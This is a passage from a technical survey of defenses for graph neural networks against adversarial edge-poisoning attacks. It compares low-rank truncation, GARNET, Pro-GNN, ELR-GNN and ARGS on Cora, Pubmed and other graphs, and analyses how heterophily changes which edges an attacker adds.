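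A large global attack changes the strong components themselves. Take two equal classes in which every node has 20 links within its class and 4 to the other. The two components that describe the average pattern have strengths of $20+4=24$ and $20-4=16$. An attacker with a 25% budget can add six links per node between the classes, which changes the strengths to 30 and 10 and raises the share of links that cross between classes from 17% to 33%. A two-component approximation reproduces this new pattern. The false edges are now part of the average, so no choice of $r$ can separate them from the original ones. By contrast, a few false edges at one node barely affect the average.

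This also explains why a small global attack can fail where a large one succeeds. With a 5% budget, the attacker in this example can add only 1.2 links per node. The strengths become 25.2 and 14.8, so most of the contrast between the classes remains.

*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) repeats the claim that both Nettack and Metattack leave the strong components unperturbed. If Metattack did so at every budget, the accuracy of a well-chosen truncation should hardly change as the budget grows, but on Cora it fell by 29 points.

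On Pubmed, GCN-SVD lost less than one point even at a 25% attack budget, probably because it had discarded most of the graph, including the part that the attack changed. A few dozen components capture very little of Pubmed's adjacency matrix, so most nodes are left with little besides their own features. Even on the clean graph, GCN-SVD scored below the features-only model's 84.1%.

Low-rank approximation suits Polblogs better because the graph has two classes and a high average degree. Truncation lowered accuracy on the clean graph by only 0.4 points. It raised accuracy a lot at small attack budgets, but the gain disappeared at large ones because Polblogs has no node features to compensate for a corrupted graph. At a 25% budget, accuracy also had a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs.

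### GARNET

*GARNET* argues that severe truncation damages the clean graph, and that this limits accuracy under attack too, because the attacked graph shares most of its structure with the clean one. Keeping all but the weakest components would avoid the damage but takes too long to compute on a large graph. Its alternative is to compute a few strong components and build a new graph from them:

1. **Spectral embedding.** Take the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalised Laplacian $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and their eigenvectors $v_i$. Node $i$ gets row $i$ of
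$$V=\left[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\,v_1,\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\,v_r\right]$$
as its position. The defender can append the node's features.
2. **Nearest neighbours.** Join each node to the $k$ nodes closest to it. The experiments use $k=30$ on Cora and $k=50$ elsewhere.
3. **Pruning.** Compute a similar embedding $U$ from the new graph, and delete an edge if
$$s_{ij}=\frac{\|U_i-U_j\|^2}{\|V_i-V_j\|^2}$$
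is below a threshold. A low value means that the new graph already places the two nodes close together compared with their distance in $V$, so their edge adds little.
4. **Training.** Train any GNN on the remaining edges.

The pruning rule comes from a statistical model in which the columns of $V$ are samples and the best graph is the one that makes them most likely. An edge is worth keeping if increasing its weight would increase that likelihood. The number of components is roughly ten times the number of classes, or 50 for the small graphs and 500 for the large ones.

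The new graph is built from the nodes' positions, so an edge in the old graph, whether original or adversarial, reappears only if its two nodes have nearby positions. The new graph has no negative weights. Normalising by degree before the decomposition reduces the advantage of hubs. For example, a star and a five-node group, each disconnected from the rest of the graph, both have a largest normalised singular value of 1.

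*GARNET* correctly presents the new graph as restoring most of the clean graph's rank, but this doesn't mean that the lost detail has returned. The paper proves that $VV^\top$ equals the truncated normalised matrix whenever the $r$ dominant eigenvalues are non-negative, in which case $V$ contains no more information about the original edges than an ordinary truncation does. A sparse graph tends to have high rank whether or not it recovers that detail. The benefit more likely comes from turning the same components into a local, non-negative graph.

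The theoretical support for the nearest-neighbour step also has a gap. *GARNET* states a theorem that the squared distances in $V$, summed over all edges, total at most $0.25r$, but the proof omits a division by the square root of each node's degree. For a star with nine leaves and $r=1$, the sum is 2, eight times the stated bound. The bound holds if each node's position is first divided by the square root of its degree. Without that division, a hub can lie far from its low-degree neighbours, and the search may not reconnect them.

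### GARNET's results

These are accuracies in percent before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. The truncated graphs all keep 50 components.

| Graph and model | No defense | Truncation | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.4 → 56.3 | 73.9 → 62.4 | 79.6 → 73.9 |
| Cora, GPRGNN | 83.1 → 74.3 | 81.6 → 78.5 | 82.7 → 81.3 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 87.2 → 77.2 | 84.5 → 84.3 | 85.4 → 85.1 |
| Chameleon, GPRGNN | 61.4 → 53.2 | 47.3 → 45.1 | 61.1 → 60.0 |
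| Squirrel, GPRGNN | 39.5 → 35.2 | 31.4 → 23.9 | 43.4 → 42.0 |

GARNET beats plain truncation in every row, before and after the attack. On Cora, however, replacing the GCN with an undefended GPRGNN helps as much as adding GARNET to the GCN. With truncation, GPRGNN loses only 1.4 points on clean Cora, while the GCN loses 7.5, so the damage from a low rank depends on the model as well as the graph.

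Under Nettack with five changes per target, GARNET raised the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed from 66.7% to 86.1%, compared with 79.6% for truncation. On Cora the gain was smaller, from 55.7% to 67.0%. Pro-GNN slightly outperformed GARNET in a few of the GCN tests with smaller budgets.

Chameleon and Squirrel are the only heterophilous graphs in the comparison, and *GARNET* uses the original versions, which contain thousands of duplicate nodes. The duplicates affect GARNET more than most defenses because two nodes with exactly the same neighbours get the same position in $V$. The nearest-neighbour step then links copies to each other unless the appended features separate them. Copies also share a label, which leaks information between training and test nodes. GARNET turns this leak into direct edges, which probably helps explain why it improves accuracy on Squirrel even without an attack.

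Truncation's poor results there also depend on the model. *GARNET* attributes them to negative weights, which interfere with how GPRGNN adapts its averaging. With H2GCN, another model for heterophilous graphs, truncation scored slightly above the undefended model in three of four attacked settings, but it still lost a lot of accuracy on clean graphs.

*GARNET* claims to make no assumption about whether neighbours have similar attributes, but it does assume that they have similar positions in the embedding. Some heterophilous graphs violate this. In the complete bipartite graph described earlier, the eigenvector that separates the two sides has the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. GARNET keeps only the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, so every node gets the same position and the new graph loses the distinction between the sides, which plain truncation would preserve.

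In the LowBlow test on Cora mentioned earlier, with a 20% attack budget, GPRGNN scored 74.8% without a defense, 77.7% with GARNET and 26.0% with truncation. The GARNET paper describes LowBlow as an adaptive attack, but LowBlow does not account for GARNET's nearest-neighbour step. The paper used LowBlow because that step is not differentiable, which makes an attack tailored to GARNET hard to compute.

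### Running cost

GARNET's running time grows almost linearly with graph size, and on the smaller graphs it was up to 14.7 times faster than earlier defenses. On ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products, GARNET took 4 hours in total, compared with more than 11 for GNNGuard. An attack with a 50% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy from 75.7% to 62.7%, while GARNET's fell from 76.1% to 75.0%. On ogbn-arxiv, GARNET took 40 minutes and had 60.9% accuracy under an attack with the same budget, compared with 39.1% for the GCN and 41.2% for GNNGuard.

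Truncation ran out of memory on both networks, and with GPRGNN even on Pubmed, because it produces a dense matrix. For ogbn-products, that matrix would take about 24 terabytes at four bytes per entry. With a model like the GCN, the program can avoid this by storing the singular vectors and multiplying the features by one factor of $A_r$ after another, without forming the full matrix. For Pubmed with 50 components, that means storing about 2 million numbers instead of 389 million. Computing the components still takes time, and saving memory doesn't recover the accuracy that truncation loses.

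## Learning a cleaned graph under all three assumptions

GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD clean the graph once and then train a classifier on the result, so any mistake in the cleaning is permanent. Pro-GNN, by Jin and colleagues, learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ while it trains the classifier, so it can keep correcting the matrix. Sparsity, low rank and feature smoothness are penalties in its loss rather than hard rules, so an edge that violates one of them can survive if keeping it lowers the other terms enough to offset the penalty.

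### The objective

Let $A$ be the observed graph, which may be poisoned, and $\theta$ the weights of a GCN. Pro-GNN looks for

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat L X)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S),$$

where $S$ is symmetric and its entries lie between 0 and 1. Each term has its own job:

- $\|A-S\|_F^2$, the sum of squared differences between the two matrices, keeps $S$ close to the observed graph. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed changes few edges. Without this term, an empty graph would minimise the next three.
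- $\|S\|_1$, the sum of the entries, favours few and weak edges.
- $\|S\|_*$, the nuclear norm, favours low rank.
- $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)$ penalises edges between nodes with different features. $\hat L$ is the normalised Laplacian of $S$, and the term equals $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\|x_i/\sqrt{d_i}-x_j/\sqrt{d_j}\|^2$, where $d_i$ is node $i$'s degree in $S$.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}$ is the classification loss on the training nodes, so $S$ also has to be a graph on which the GCN can fit the known labels.

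The smoothness term measures similarity differently from a Jaccard filter. On raw word lists, the squared difference between two papers is the number of words that appear in only one of them. Two 30-word papers that share ten words differ by 40, while two 10-word papers that share none differ by 20. If all four papers have the same degree, Pro-GNN penalises an edge between the first pair twice as much as an edge between the second pair, although a Jaccard filter would keep the first edge and delete the second.

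### One round of the algorithm

The $\ell_1$ and nuclear norms have no gradient at zero, so Pro-GNN handles them in separate shrinkage steps. It starts from $S=A$ and repeats this round, with learning rate $\eta$:

1. Take a gradient step on the closeness, smoothness and classification terms.
2. Decompose $S$, subtract $\eta\beta$ from every singular value, set negative results to zero, and rebuild the matrix.
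3. Move every entry towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, stopping at zero.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose, then clip the entries to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Train the GCN's weights on the new $S$ for a few steps.

The earlier graph of two fully connected groups of five nodes, joined by one false edge, shows what steps 2 and 3 do. This example subtracts 1 from the singular values and 0.15 from the entries, far more than in a real round, so that a single pass has a visible effect.

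| | Before | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 5.24, 4.83, 0.83, 0.76 | 4.24, 3.83, 0, 0 | |
| Edges inside a group | 1 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| The false edge | 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Each end of the false edge to the other members of the opposite group | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Like truncation, step 2 moves much of the false edge's weight to eight weak links around it, so each end still receives about 25% as much weight from the opposite group as from its own. Step 3 then deletes the weak links, which lowers this ratio to 6%. In this example, neither the low-rank penalty nor the sparsity penalty achieves this reduction alone.

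Whether they work together like this in practice depends on $\alpha$. Zhu and colleagues, who later tested Pro-GNN, list settings of $\eta=0.01$, $\beta=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.0005$. With these settings, each round subtracts 0.015 from each singular value and only 0.000005 from each entry.

Unlike a filter, step 2 can also restore a missing edge. If an attacker deletes one edge inside a group of five, subtracting 1 from the singular values restores it with a weight of 0.57. The method would also add an edge between two group members who were never linked, because it cannot distinguish deleted edges from ones that never existed.

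### What the sparsity penalty can do alone

Suppose only the closeness and sparsity terms are active. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each entry $s$ of $S$. Where the observed graph has an edge, the entry minimises

$$(1-s)^2+\alpha s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = 1-\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

for $\alpha$ up to 2, and $s=0$ beyond that. Where the graph has no edge, the entry minimises $s^2+\alpha s$ and stays at 0. The solution is therefore $S=(1-\alpha/2)A$. Every edge ends up with the same weight, whether it was in the clean graph or the attacker added it, and at $\alpha=2$ they all vanish together. The edges are also equal after every single round, because they start equal and step 3 subtracts the same amount from each. No choice of $\alpha$ can make this penalty prefer original edges.

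It can reduce the influence of the graph as a whole. The GCN adds self-loops of weight 1 to whatever matrix it receives. In a graph where every node has four neighbours, a node's own features make up 20% of its average at $\alpha=0$, 33% at $\alpha=1$ and 100% at $\alpha=2$, where the GCN is a features-only classifier.

The ablation by Jin and colleagues roughly agrees. They kept one of the four weights $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\lambda$ at a time and set the others to zero. Sparsity alone helped little on Cora and Citeseer when the attack was small, but it beat the undefended GCN when the attack was large. We would expect this if the penalty makes the GCN rely more on each node's own features, since a features-only model beats the GCN by almost 15 points on Cora at a 25% budget. But $\alpha$ may have been too small to have this effect. In a separate sensitivity test they tried values up to 0.064,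 where the edges still keep 97% of their weight. If the ablation stayed in that range, the penalty should have done almost nothing, and the gain needs another explanation, such as variation between runs.

### Low rank, smoothness and labels

Jin and colleagues based the low-rank and homophily assumptions on the rise in rank and the large feature differences they saw under Metattack. They also found that rank fell faster when they removed adversarial edges than when they removed normal ones. Without this result, the rise in rank would prove little, because deleting a true edge can also raise it.

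On Pubmed and Polblogs, the adversarial edges had much smaller weights in the learned matrix $S$ than the normal edges. Polblogs has no node features, so the smoothness term can't have caused the difference there, and the sparsity penalty can't separate the two kinds of edges by itself. The difference on Polblogs must have come from the nuclear norm and the classification loss.

In the ablation, the nuclear norm was the most effective single term, and smoothness alone also did much better than the undefended GCN. The classification loss alone was effective against small attacks but became less so as the attacks grew. On Cora at a 10% budget, a well-chosen nuclear norm weight $\beta$ improved accuracy by more than 10% over the same model with $\beta=0$. Full Pro-GNN scores 79.0% there and the undefended GCN 70.4%, so without the nuclear norm, the remaining terms, at the weights chosen for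 them, gave roughly no improvement over the undefended GCN.

It is not obvious why the nuclear norm helps so much. When it is combined with only the closeness term, the solution subtracts $\beta/2$ from every singular value. At $\beta=2$, this lowers the edges of an isolated fully connected group of ten from 1 to 0.8, those of an isolated triangle to 0.33, and the edge of an isolated pair to 0. A hub's edges to 16 otherwise unconnected neighbours fall only to 0.75. Like truncation, the penalty mostly preserves the edges of hubs and large groups but removes most of the edge weight from nodes in small groups, including weight on true edges. Those nodes then depend mainly on their own features.

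That may account for a good part of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of GCN-SVD that differ only in whether they add self-loops before or after truncation. Adding them afterwards keeps them at full strength while the other entries shrink. With 50 components on attacked Cora, accuracy was 60.1% with self-loops added afterwards and 47.8% with them added before. Pro-GNN also adds self-loops after shrinking the graph.

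### Results under Metattack

These are the accuracies on Cora, in percent. The two-stage version learns $S$ first, then trains the GCN. For comparison, the features-only model scores 62.1% at every budget.

| Budget | GCN | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN | Two-stage Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.50 | 83.42 | 82.98 | |
| 5% | 76.55 | 82.78 | 82.27 | 73.70 |
| 10% | 70.39 | 77.91 | 79.03 | |
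| 15% | 65.10 | 76.01 | 76.40 | 75.38 |
| 20% | 59.56 | 68.78 | 73.32 | |
| 25% | 47.53 | 56.54 | 69.72 | 70.57 |

Pro-GNN lowers accuracy by half a point on the clean graph and raises it by 22 points at the largest attack budget. The smoothness term makes little difference at perturbation rates up to 15%. At 25% it adds 13 points, and without it Pro-GNN would be less accurate than a model that ignores the graph. At the same rate, the term adds 2.6 points on Citeseer and almost nothing on Pubmed.

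Jin and colleagues overstate the case for learning the graph and the classifier together. At 5%, the joint version beats the two-stage version by more than 8 points, but the two-stage version does worse there than an undefended GCN and worse than its own result at 15%, which looks like a problem with its settings. At 25%, the two-stage version is slightly ahead.

On Polblogs, where Pro-GNN has to run without the smoothness term, it scored 79.6% at a 20% budget, against 57.3% for GCN-SVD and 51.3% for the GCN. On the clean graph, it scored 2.5 points below the GCN. On Pubmed, it lost only half a point at a 25% budget, under an approximate version of Metattack that needs less memory.

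### Two conflicting results on Cora

Zhu and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN on Cora with Metattack at a 20% budget and got 45.10%, while Jin and colleagues got 73.32%. Both groups used the same 2,485-node graph, the same 10/10/80 split sizes and the variant of the attack that relies on predicted labels. The 28-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in the defense. Zhu and colleagues list $\lambda=0$ in their settings, which switches off the smoothness term, so the right comparison is with 68.78%, the result without smoothness. A gap of 24 points remains.

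| Cora, 20% budget | Jin and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| Features-only | 62.1 | 64.6 |
| GCN, attacked | 59.6 | 32.0 |
| GCN-SVD, self-loops added after truncation, attacked | 58.9 | 60.1 to 65.5 |
| Pro-GNN without smoothness, attacked | 68.8 | 45.1 |

The two studies' results for the clean GCN and the features-only model are close, so the data and the splits probably don't explain the discrepancy. Their results for the attacked GCN differ by almost 28 points. Zhu and colleagues generated their own three sets of changed edges, which evidently did far more harm to an undefended GCN, more than even the 25% attack in the older experiment. Pro-GNN without smoothness beat the GCN on the same attacked graph by 9 points in one study and 13 in the other, so the two results look compatible so far.

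However, GCN-SVD's plain truncation held up at least as well under the newer attack as under the older one, so a low-rank defense could have resisted the newer attack. Pro-GNN's settings may explain why Pro-GNN did not. At $\beta=1.5$, the closeness and nuclear-norm terms together subtract only 0.75 from each singular value, which leaves the strong components nearly intact, whereas truncation keeps only 5 or 50 components. Jin and colleagues tuned their settings on validation data, while Zhu and colleagues list a single Pro-GNN configuration for all their graphs.

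GNNGuard, which relies on feature similarity, scored 74.2% on the same attacked graphs, so leaving out the smoothness term probably lowered Pro-GNN's accuracy a lot. The 45.10% was measured with Pro-GNN's feature term off and a mild low-rank penalty, so it doesn't refute the 73.32%. But it shows that the method's success depends on its settings and on the strength of the attack. Running the full version on the newer graphs would show how much of the gap each factor explains.

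Results on Citeseer vary by a similar amount at the same budget. Jin and colleagues report 70.0% for the full version. Zhu and colleagues report 46.6% for the version without smoothness, below the 49.4% of their attacked GCN. *Unveiling Adversarially Robust Graph Lottery Tickets* (Dutta Chowdhury, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.0%. Both later values are below the features-only scores for Citeseer, which are 63.8% in the first study and 67.7% in the second.

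Results on targeted attacks also depend on how the test is set up. Jin and colleagues let Nettack change up to five edges at nodes with more than ten neighbours, and Pro-GNN beat the other defenses in most cases. Zhu and colleagues chose 60 targets at random and allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours. Pro-GNN, again without smoothness, classified 48.9% of the Cora targets correctly, against 18.3% for the GCN and 64.4% for the features-only model. None of these attacks was adapted to Pro-GNN. On FB100, where a neighbour's label is almost no help in predicting a node's own, Pro-GNN scored below the features-only model even before an attack.

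### Running time and tuning

Step 2 needs a full singular value decomposition of a dense matrix in every round, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* reports that 1,000 rounds on one graphics card took 18.6 hours on Cora, 12.2 on Citeseer and 2.1 on Polblogs. GCN-SVD took about a minute on Cora. Cora has twice as many nodes as Polblogs and took nearly nine times as long, close to the eightfold increase expected from cubic growth. At that rate, 1,000 rounds on Pubmed would take more than a year, so Jin and colleagues must have used fewer rounds, faster hardware or a faster decomposition to get their results for that graph.

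The running time also makes tuning slow. Trying three values for each of the four weights on Cora means 81 runs, or about nine weeks on that card. Jin and colleagues tested much wider ranges in their sensitivity test, varying $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ each by a factor of 256. Large values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ hurt accuracy because both terms push the learned graph towards having no edges.

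An empty graph can still be an acceptable outcome under a heavy attack, because it gives the features-only score. A search that includes the empty graph should rarely do much worse than that, if the validation nodes come from the same attacked graph. Without smoothness, Pro-GNN scored 56.54% on Cora at a 25% budget, 5.6 points below what an empty graph would have given, so extending the range of $\alpha$ to 2 would have been an easy safeguard.

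Pro-GNN also doesn't directly defend against evasion attacks. It learns weights for the graph used in training, so if someone changes edges later, the defender has to learn a new $S$.

### ELR-GNN: a factored low-rank graph

ELR-GNN, the method that *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* proposes, avoids the repeated decompositions. It decomposes the observed matrix once, keeps the $d$ largest singular values in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_d$ and their vectors in $U_d$, and represents the cleaned graph as

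$$A_d = U_d\,\Sigma_d\,U_d^\top.$$

Training changes $U_d$ and keeps $\Sigma_d$ fixed. In each round, the method sets entries of $A_d$ below a threshold to zero, normalises the result by degree and passes it to a GCN. The loss combines classification error, closeness to the observed graph and a penalty on large values in $U_d\Sigma_d^{1/2}$. Low rank is now built into the formula instead of being encouraged by a penalty. The loss has no smoothness term, so the method doesn't need node features to clean the graph.

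On Cora, ELR-GNN took 119 seconds, while Pro-GNN took 18.6 hours. ELR-GNN's accuracy fell only from 80.7% on the clean graph to 76.7% at a 25% budget, where Pro-GNN's was 69.7%. At budgets of 0% and 5%, ELR-GNN was about 2 points less accurate than Pro-GNN. On Polblogs, ELR-GNN reached 76.7% at a 25% budget, compared with 63.1% for Pro-GNN, but Pro-GNN was more accurate at 10%, 15% and 20%.

*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* takes most of the Pro-GNN accuracies from Jin and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. This is a risk because two versions of the same attack differed so much on Cora. The paper's own run of GCN-SVD, which provides a partial check, scored 49.7% on Cora at 25%, close to the older study's 52.1%, which suggests the attacks were similarly strong. On Citeseer it scored 64.8%, compared with 57.2% in the older study, so the attack there may have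 been milder or the number of components better chosen.

The ablation on Polblogs supports the earlier point about sparsity. Removing the threshold lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.6 points, depending on the budget. Removing the closeness term lowered it from 76.7% to 52.2% at a 25% budget, hardly better than the undefended GCN's 49.2%.

The formula for $A_d$ is correct only if the left and right singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are identical, but they have opposite signs wherever the eigenvalue is negative. Using only $U_d$ turns those eigenvalues positive. For a hub with 16 neighbours that have no other links, the starting graph loses the edges between the hub and its neighbours and links the neighbours to each other with a weight of 0.25. In a complete bipartite graph, every node would lose its links to the other side and gain links to its own. Training can change $U_d$, but the product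 can never have a negative eigenvalue before thresholding. On a citation graph this may do little damage or even help, since papers with a common neighbour often share a subject.

ELR-GNN is faster than Pro-GNN, but it still computes a weight for every pair of nodes before applying the threshold. Its tests cover three graphs, the largest with 2,485 nodes.

### ARGS: pruning under a homophily loss

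ARGS, the method of Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, drops the low-rank assumption and only ever deletes edges. Its main purpose is to make GNNs cheaper to run: it looks for a sparse graph and a sparse network that together classify as accurately as the full versions, even if the graph is poisoned. It works in rounds:

1. Train a features-only classifier on the labelled nodes, once, and keep its confident predictions for test nodes as extra labels (pseudo-labels).
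2. Give every edge and every network weight an adjustable mask value, and train the masks and the GNN together. The loss adds up the errors on training labels and pseudo-labels, a smoothness penalty like Pro-GNN's without the degree normalisation, and sparsity penalties on both sets of masks.
3. Delete the 5% of remaining edges and the 20% of remaining network weights with the lowest mask values.
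4. Reset the surviving network weights to their initial values and repeat from step 2 until the graph and the network are sparse enough.

The sparsity penalty again applies equally to every edge, so the ranking in step 3 must come from the smoothness penalty and the labels. For heterophilous graphs, ARGS replaces the features in the smoothness penalty with positions from DeepWalk, a method that places nodes close together if random walks often visit both. The walks run on the attacked graph, so the attacker can influence those positions.

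Against PGD at a 20% budget on Cora, ARGS reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for GNNGuard, 66.7% for GARNET and 63.4% for Pro-GNN. It did so with about 4% of the arithmetic that Pro-GNN's classifier needs to make predictions. Under Metattack on Citeseer, ARGS matched GARNET at about 73%. An attack adapted to ARGS lowered its accuracy on Cora by only about 3 points at a 10% budget.

The counts in Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues' example don't support crediting this to the removal of adversarial edges. After 20 rounds on Cora, ARGS had removed 68.1% of the added edges between two training nodes, 47.3% of those between a training node and a test node, and 14.3% of those between two test nodes. Most of the added edges joined a training node to a test node, so ARGS removed at most 58% of the added edges overall. But removing 5% of the remaining edges in each of 20 rounds removes about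 64% of all edges, so ARGS must have removed original edges at a higher rate than added ones.

The robustness more likely comes from the pseudo-labels. They are produced by a classifier that uses only node features, so an attack on the edges can't corrupt them, and ARGS uses them both to rank edges and to train the final network. If the pseudo-labels are the source, ARGS should do well where features predict the classes, as on Cora and Citeseer, and lose much of its advantage where they don't.

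## What happens when neighbours do not share labels

Similarity filters work on citation networks because attackers there benefit from connecting dissimilar nodes, and few original edges connect such nodes. When neighbours don't share labels, many original edges also resemble an attacker's, and the most damaging new edge sometimes connects two nodes of the same class.

### Which changes hurt a classifier

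Zhu and colleagues proved two theorems about this in a simplified setting:

- The model is a two-layer GNN without ReLU. Each layer averages a node's features with its neighbours'.
- There are $C$ classes, and every node's features point to its own class, with the same amount of uniform noise.
- Every node has the same mix of neighbours: a share $h$ from its own class and the rest spread evenly over the other classes.
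- The target and the training nodes all have $d$ neighbours.
- After training, the attacker adds or removes one edge between the target and a partner, a correctly classified node with $d_a$ neighbours.

The damage is the drop in the target's margin, its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.

Theorem 1 covers graphs where $h$ is at least $1/C$, the level expected by chance. On these graphs, a change does damage only if it lowers homophily, either by adding an edge between the target and a node of another class or by removing an edge between the target and a node of the same class. Not every change that lowers homophily is an effective attack. Changes to the target's own edges do more damage than changes two steps away.

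Theorem 2 covers any $h$, and below chance the answer can flip. Rearranging the expression in the proof shows why. If the partner belongs to the target's class, a new edge changes the target's margin by a positive multiple of

$$R=\frac{1}{d+1}+\frac{1}{d_a+1}+\frac{d_a}{d_a+1}\cdot\frac{hC-1}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms come from the partner's own features, which support the correct class. The third comes from the features of the partner's neighbours, which reach the target through the partner. The neighbours' features support the correct class when $h$ is above $1/C$ and count against it when $h$ is below. On a homophilous graph all three terms are positive, which gives Theorem 1. On a heterophilous graph the third term is negative, and it can outweigh the other two if both nodes have many neighbours. In that case, adding a same-class edge or removing an edge to another class does damage.

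With five classes and a target of degree 10, the reversal requires a partner with at least 7 neighbours and an $h$ below $(7d_a-48)/(55d_a)$:

| Partner's degree | Same-class edges do damage if $h$ is below |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | never |
| 7 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.110 |
| Unlimited | 0.127 |

Chance-level homophily in this example is 0.20, so a graph can be clearly heterophilous without any reversal. Reversal never affects targets with at most $C-2$ neighbours, which is three here. The theorem also excludes $h=(d-C+1)/(dC)$, or 0.12 in this example, because averaging then erases all information about the classes.

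The reversal hardly matters for the two graphs that Zhu and colleagues use as heterophilous examples. FB100, a Facebook friendship network labelled by gender, has an $h$ of 0.531, slightly above chance for two classes, so Theorem 1 applies. Snap Patents, a patent citation network labelled by grant date, has five classes and an $h$ of 0.134. Under the formula, a reversal on this graph requires a target with at least about a dozen neighbours, and a target of that degree would need a partner with close to 200 neighbours. The average patent in the sample has 5.3. The theorems therefore predict that an attacker will nearly always join nodes of different classes on both graphs. Exceptions are possible because real nodes differ in their mix of neighbours.

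### The edges Nettack adds

To test the prediction, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack make one change per target and kept the changes that made a GCN misclassify the target. All of these changes added an edge, except for one deletion on Cora. The table compares them with the original edges, of which a fraction $1-h$ join nodes of different classes.

| Graph | Effective changes | Raised heterophily, by true labels | Raised heterophily, by the GCN's predicted labels | Original edges between different classes |
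|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 26.4% |
| FB100 | 112 | 50% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 64.71% | 100% | 86.6% |

On the citation networks, the prediction holds in every case. On FB100 and Snap Patents, it holds only if we use the labels the GCN predicted instead of the true ones. Nettack chose partners that the GCN assigned to another class, but the GCN's accuracy on the clean graphs is about 54% on FB100 and 27% on Snap Patents, so many of the partners really belonged to the target's class. Whenever the GCN had classified the partner correctly, the two nodes had different labels, as the theorems predict.

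The perfect score by predicted labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nettack picks edges that mislead a simplified GCN and is therefore almost certain to choose nodes that a GCN places in another class. The experiment does show that an attacker exploits the class the model predicts for a node, which can differ from the node's true label.

Filtering out edges between different classes can fail even if the defender knows every true label. On Cora, this would remove every edge that Nettack added and about a fifth of the original ones. On FB100, it would remove 50% of the added edges and 47% of the original ones, hardly better than deleting edges at random. On Snap Patents, it would remove 65% of the added edges and 87% of the original ones, which is worse than random. There, 35% of Nettack's edges join nodes of the same class, compared with 13% of the original edges. Adding them would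 therefore raise $h$ slightly, and an analyst watching for a fall in $h$ would miss the attack.

On both graphs, nearly all the partners had only one or two neighbours, and none had more than five. The formula also explains this preference. With Snap Patents' values and a target of degree 10, $R$ is about 9 times as large for a partner with one neighbour as for a partner with 20, because having fewer neighbours dilutes the partner's features less. (The proof gives the new edge a weight of $1/(d_a+1)$, which makes the difference almost 100-fold, but with plain averaging at the target the weight would depend on the target's degree. The sign of $R$ is the same either way, so both theorems still hold.) A defender might use this pattern as a warning sign in a network where poorly connected nodes rarely gain links to strangers. An attacker who knew about it could choose better-connected partners,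 but the attack would then do less damage.

### Why feature similarity no longer separates the edges

The GCN classifies a node by averaging features over all nodes within two steps, so an attacker looks to connect it to a node whose average indicates another class. In a homophilous graph, a node's own features usually resemble that node's average. A filter that compares raw features therefore catches many of the attacker's edges, even though the attacker chose them by comparing averages. When neighbours have different labels, a node's own features are a much weaker guide to its average.

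In the extreme case, no neighbours share a label. An example is a trading network in which every buyer is linked to four sellers and every seller to four buyers, and each node's features show which it is. After one round of averaging each node with its neighbours, a buyer's features are 20% buyer and 80% seller, and a seller's are the reverse. After a second round, the buyer's features are 68% buyer, so the model classifies it correctly. Adding a link to a seller would raise this to 70%, while adding one to another buyer would lower it to 64%. Adding links to three buyers who each have 20 sellers instead of four would lower it to 49.7%, and the model would label the original buyer a seller.

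The attacker's edges here join nodes with identical features, while the original edges join nodes with no features in common, so a similarity filter would keep all the adversarial edges and delete all the original ones. This would stop the attack, because links between buyers can't mislead a model once the sellers' features no longer flow through them. But the classifier would have to rely on features alone, without any information the original links held about traders whose features are ambiguous.

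Most real graphs are less tidy. On Chameleon, the features of the nodes' neighbours separated original edges from added ones, but the nodes' own features didn't.

Zhu and Ai, who made these measurements, argue that defenses should compare neighbours' features on any graph. They support this with a theorem that relates the attacker's loss to the similarity matrix $K=A^\tau X(A^\tau X)^\top$, where $\tau$ is the number of averaging steps. They conclude that attackers tend to connect pairs of nodes with low values in $K$, on homophilous and heterophilous graphs alike, but the proof doesn't support this. It describes how the loss changes when training updates the model's weights and the graph stays fixed. The result is a sum over all pairs of nodes, linked or not, and doesn't show how adding an edge between two nodes would change the loss.

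The trading network is a counterexample. Two buyers have only sellers as neighbours, so their neighbours' features match perfectly, while a buyer's neighbours and a seller's neighbours have no features in common. Comparing neighbours would again keep the harmful edges and delete the original ones. The Chameleon measurements are still evidence about Metattack and MinMax, the attacks tested there, but more than half of that graph's nodes are duplicates, so the measurements are not a strong basis for a general rule.

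### How the standard defenses performed

Zhu and colleagues also ran Nettack as a poisoning attack against several defenses. As in their Cora test, they attacked 180 random targets per graph and allowed as many changes per target as it had neighbours. The average FB100 user has 78 friends, so the attacker could double a typical target's links. The table shows accuracy on the targets in percent.

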